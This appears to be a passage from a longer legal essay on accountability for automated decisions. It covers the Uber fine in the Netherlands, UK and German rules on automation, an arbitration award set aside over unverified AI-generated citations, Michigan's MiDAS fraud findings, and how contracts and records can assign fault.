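The Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber depended partly on a step that Uber considered provisional. The European Data Protection Board summarises the ruling in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. When Uber's software suspected a driver of fraud, or when customers' ratings were too low, it automatically suspended the driver's account. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while locked out. The authority held that these were fully automated decisions and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022.

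According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the authority made its decision on 17 August 2026 and publicly confirmed it four days later. Uber replied that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to inflate the fare, were usually brief, and that it didn't permanently close those accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent closures over low ratings.

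The two sides disagree less about the facts of the suspensions than about which step matters. A reviewer can reopen an account after three days, but the driver has still lost three days' income. The authority treated the suspension as a decision in its own right, so a human review of whether to make it permanent came too late. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the original complaint, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that the authority believed a human review has to be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's was not.

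The dispute over permanent closures is about facts, and a good decision record would settle it by showing who opened each driver's file, what they saw and whether they could have kept the account open.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes suspensions for suspected fraud and the other years under investigation, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

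### The British and German rules

Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) concludes that companies should keep a person available to step in when someone feels unfairly treated by the automation. That advice suits British law better than Article 22, under which an organisation also needs one of the three exceptions.

On 5 February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards. According to Mills & Reeve, a business can now justify such a decision by its own legitimate interests if it informs people and lets them contest the decision and obtain a human review. A public authority would normally rely on its statutory task instead. The new articles are stricter about sensitive data, such as health data.

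Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how much of the decision came from profiling. Under Article 22D, a minister can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. This could give agencies the clear answer that the SCHUFA ruling lacks, but it also lets a government that uses automated systems help decide which of its own decisions count as solely automated.

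Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (a range within which courts accept the authority's own evaluation). The second condition depends on how much choice the statute leaves the authority, regardless of how serious the decision's effects are. Under such a rule, a change from "must" to "may" in the statute, like the one Australia's employment department overlooked, would itself be a signal to stop full automation.

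Section 35a doesn't exclude everything that requires judgement, though. German courts usually decide for themselves whether a vague term applies to the facts, and then the authority has no margin of assessment. A program might therefore be allowed to decide whether Nadia had a "reasonable excuse" for reporting her hours late, although it has no good way to do so.

The Act doesn't govern social benefits, which are covered by section 31a of the tenth book of the German Social Code. That section allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person provides and the automatic process would not have found, such as Nadia's loan.

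| Rule | What it mainly asks | Could software alone refuse Nadia's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Did software alone make a decision with serious effects? | Only if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Was a person meaningfully involved? | Yes, if she can contest the refusal and get a human review |
| Germany, section 35a | Does the law leave the authority a choice? | The section doesn't cover social benefits |
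| Germany, section 31a of the Social Code | Does this case need an official? | Yes, until she tells the agency about the loan |

German agencies must also comply with Article 22. The two kinds of rule work well together because one is based on how the decision affects Nadia and the other on what kind of thinking the decision requires.

### An arbitrator who lets software decide

The test in data protection law is whether a person took part in the decision, but it may also matter whether it was the right person. A statute gives a power to a particular office, and the parties to an arbitration choose a particular arbitrator. Neither the office nor the arbitrator can simply pass the decision to someone else.

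This principle worked against a taxpayer in the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer entered details into a template, and the system produced a letter telling Pintarich that he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office later demanded further interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive it. Someone who receives such a letter cannot know whether an official went through that process. The Australian statutes that treat a computer's decision as an official's avoid this problem.

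In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court had to decide whether an arbitrator had handed over his task. Osman, a care provider in Montreal, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for 23 months in which it had places available but received no payment. Under its agreement with the health authority, it had 90 days to submit a disagreement in writing, but its association did so only in August 2024, almost three years after the authority's final refusal. The arbitrator heard the parties for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later.

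Courts in Quebec can't set aside an arbitration award for being wrong, so even one that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous" stands. Osman and the association therefore argued, among other things, that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure because he had delegated part of his decision to a generative AI tool. They pointed out that the award relied on cases and legal writing that did not exist.

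Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports that the court accepted this argument because parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a reasoned decision from that person. The invented sources were central to this arbitrator's reasoning and he had not verified them, so the court found that he had in effect delegated his authority. It gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. According to Wolters Kluwer, this seems to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

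The court did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* says they must remain personally responsible for the award's reasoning and authorities. The award could have survived if this arbitrator had checked his sources, or if the invented ones had concerned a side issue. Administrative Law Matters calls the case a cautionary tale for anyone with adjudicative functions. That would include a benefits official who signs a model's draft without reading it.

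One objection to the court's inference is that the arbitrator may have concluded on his own that the 90-day limit was valid and then asked a chatbot for cases to support it. That would be careless research, but the decision would still be his. The court would probably answer that giving reasons is part of the job, and that an arbitrator who leaves the reasons to a program has not done the part that makes the outcome legitimate.

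The bigger difficulty is proving that an arbitrator relied on AI to decide. Fictitious sources exposed the Quebec arbitrator, but there is no such trace if the model cites only real cases, even when the arbitrator has read very little. In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, a claimant who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a federal court in California to set aside the award. According to Mondaq, he alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. His evidence was that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article, wanted to finish before a trip, and issued a 29-page award shortly after the last submissions. The claimant also said that the award showed signs of AI generation and mentioned facts that nobody had presented.

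All this would also fit a person who wrote quickly and a little carelessly. The claimant argued that courts set aside awards when someone other than the appointed arbitrator has made the decision, and that they should do the same when an AI has made it. The court never considered the argument, because it dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. If such a case goes to trial, the claimant will want to see the arbitrator's prompts and drafts, but it isn't clear that a court would order their disclosure.

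Parties who use the AI Arbitrator would have a weaker complaint about the drafting, because they agree in advance that software will write the preliminary decision. But the rules also provide for review by a human arbitrator. If an arbitrator signed the draft unread, the parties could argue that they had not received the procedure they agreed to.

### Many hands and the last pair

Finding the step that counts as the decision doesn't necessarily show who is to blame for a mistake. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Many people contributed to Nadia's refusal. A policy official may have asked for a check on deposits without mentioning loans, and a programmer may have turned the request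 into a sum. A tester may have tried only claimants with wages, and a manager may have cut the time for reading files. None of them decided to refuse people who borrow from relatives, and each can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented it.

Helen Nissenbaum added in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that people have further excuses when computers are involved. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the machine, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh pointed out in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that systems now often depend on services from several companies, each of which may know little about the chain beyond its immediate neighbours.

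Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design that made them likely.

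The aftermath of the fatal 2018 accident with Uber's test car in Arizona fits her description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been watching a video, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching the road for hours in case a car that mostly drove itself made a mistake, and people are known to be bad at this kind of monitoring.

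Caseworkers in a benefits office are the last to handle a decision, and automation bias makes them likely to miss some of the software's errors. Their signature on each refusal then makes those errors look like theirs. The law on automated decisions can unintentionally encourage this. By adding a signature, an agency gains someone to blame and may take its decisions out of Article 22 of the GDPR, which would reduce its obligations to claimants. The requirement that human involvement be meaningful is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if a regulator or court examines what the signatory could actually do. Article 14 of the AI Act should help with the systems it covers, because it requires that overseers be able to override the output.

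### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using its fraud detection system, MiDAS, in October 2013. FAST Enterprises built it, SAS Institute supplied software for detecting fraud, and CSG Government Solutions helped the state manage the project.

The program compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. Where the figures covered different periods, it could spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked, much as Robodebt did later. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using after finding a job. If the person did not answer within ten days, the program recorded a finding of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

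The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. Robert Charette reports the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018). The last column and bottom row are calculated from his figures.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| The program with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
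| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The better-known error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings. All these percentages measure the share of fraud findings that were wrong. They don't measure the error rate for the agency's decisions as a whole, or how much real fraud MiDAS missed. Some of the people it wrongly accused had been overpaid through an honest mistake, so a mistaken fraud finding could still correctly identify an overpayment.

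The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although they may have received different cases from those the program handled alone. Still, more than four in ten accusations involving staff were false. If the law treated any decision a person took part in as a human decision, almost 10,000 false accusations would have qualified.

MiDAS also shows how easily an agency could create a moral crumple zone. If Michigan had appointed one employee to confirm every fraud finding, that person would have had about 62,800 to review in roughly 22 months. That is around 135 each working day, or three and a half minutes per finding. The employee would have confirmed most of the false accusations, and their name would have been on each one. An inquiry could then have found thousands of human errors without examining the questionnaire.

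The people accused had to choose whom to sue. One group sued individual officials and the companies in federal court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeal court allowed their due process claim against officials to proceed. But American officials are personally liable in such cases only for their own conduct, not for that of their subordinates. The claimants therefore had to overcome the problem of many hands by proving how each defendant was connected with what had gone wrong.

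Another group sued the agency itself. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million. These claimants had to show what the agency had done to them, but not which official or company had caused it. The case still took seven years from the first filing to the settlement, and Michigan taxpayers paid for it rather than the people who designed the questionnaire.

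### Contracts and records that locate a fault

Nadia should not have to find out which component failed before she can claim her money. She has dealt only with the agency, which chose the suppliers and wrote the contracts. The fairest arrangement is probably for the agency to answer to her for the entire chain and then recover what it can from whoever caused the mistake, so that she does not have to pursue five defendants.

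The agency can only do this if it has a record from each step and a contract that assigns the fault.

| What went wrong | Record that would show it | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The bank data arrived without payers' names | The data as received, with the time | The supplier of the data, if the contract promised names |
| The program labelled a loan as wages without any evidence | The label, the evidence for it and the software version | The supplier, if the program was less accurate than the contract required, and otherwise the agency |
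| The code counted loans as income | The interpretation that the agency's lawyers approved | The agency if it approved that reading, the supplier if the code departed from it |
| A caseworker signed although the text messages were in the file | What the screen showed, and the caseworker's workload that day | The agency, unless the caseworker had the time and information to notice |

An end-to-end program would leave the agency with one supplier, which makes it easier to say who should pay but harder to prove that the program was defective rather than the data the agency fed into it. With components, each supplier can blame the others, so the contracts also have to cover the connections between the steps. If one company delivers dates in the American order and the next reads them in the European order, both may have met their specifications. The agency could make one contractor responsible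 for testing the whole chain, or accept that responsibility itself.

Contracts often limit what a supplier has to pay. Suppose a company charges two million euros for the labelling program, its liability is capped at that price, and the program mislabels loans in 10,000 claims. The agency has to pay those benefits late, but it owed them all along, so the supplier should not have to cover them. If reopening each file costs 50 euros and compensating each person for losses such as late fees costs 200, the extra bill is 2.5 million euros, and the agency has to bear at least 500,000 of it. A higher cap would raise the price of the contract, since the supplier has to insure itself. But an agency that agrees to a low cap should know that it keeps most of the risk of a fault repeated across thousands of claims.

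The contract should also require the supplier to keep old versions of the program, hand over the records when someone appeals, and explain the program to a court or auditor. A trade secret can justify showing some of this only to a judge, as the Court of Justice allowed in C-203/22, but it cannot justify withholding it from everyone. These requirements are useful only if someone at the agency understands the supplier's answers. An agency that has laid off the staff who knew the old process, as Michigan's did, may depend on the supplier to tell it whether the supplier made a mistake.

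Detailed records can make a moral crumple zone worse if they cover only the people at the end of the process. An agency may log every click and every minute of its caseworkers' day because the software makes that easy, while the reasons for setting the threshold at 80 are in the inbox of a manager who has left. After a mistake, the log will show that a caseworker spent 90 seconds on Nadia's file, but not who decided that 90 seconds should be enough. The record also needs to name who approved each rule, threshold, software update and caseload target, with the date and the reasons.
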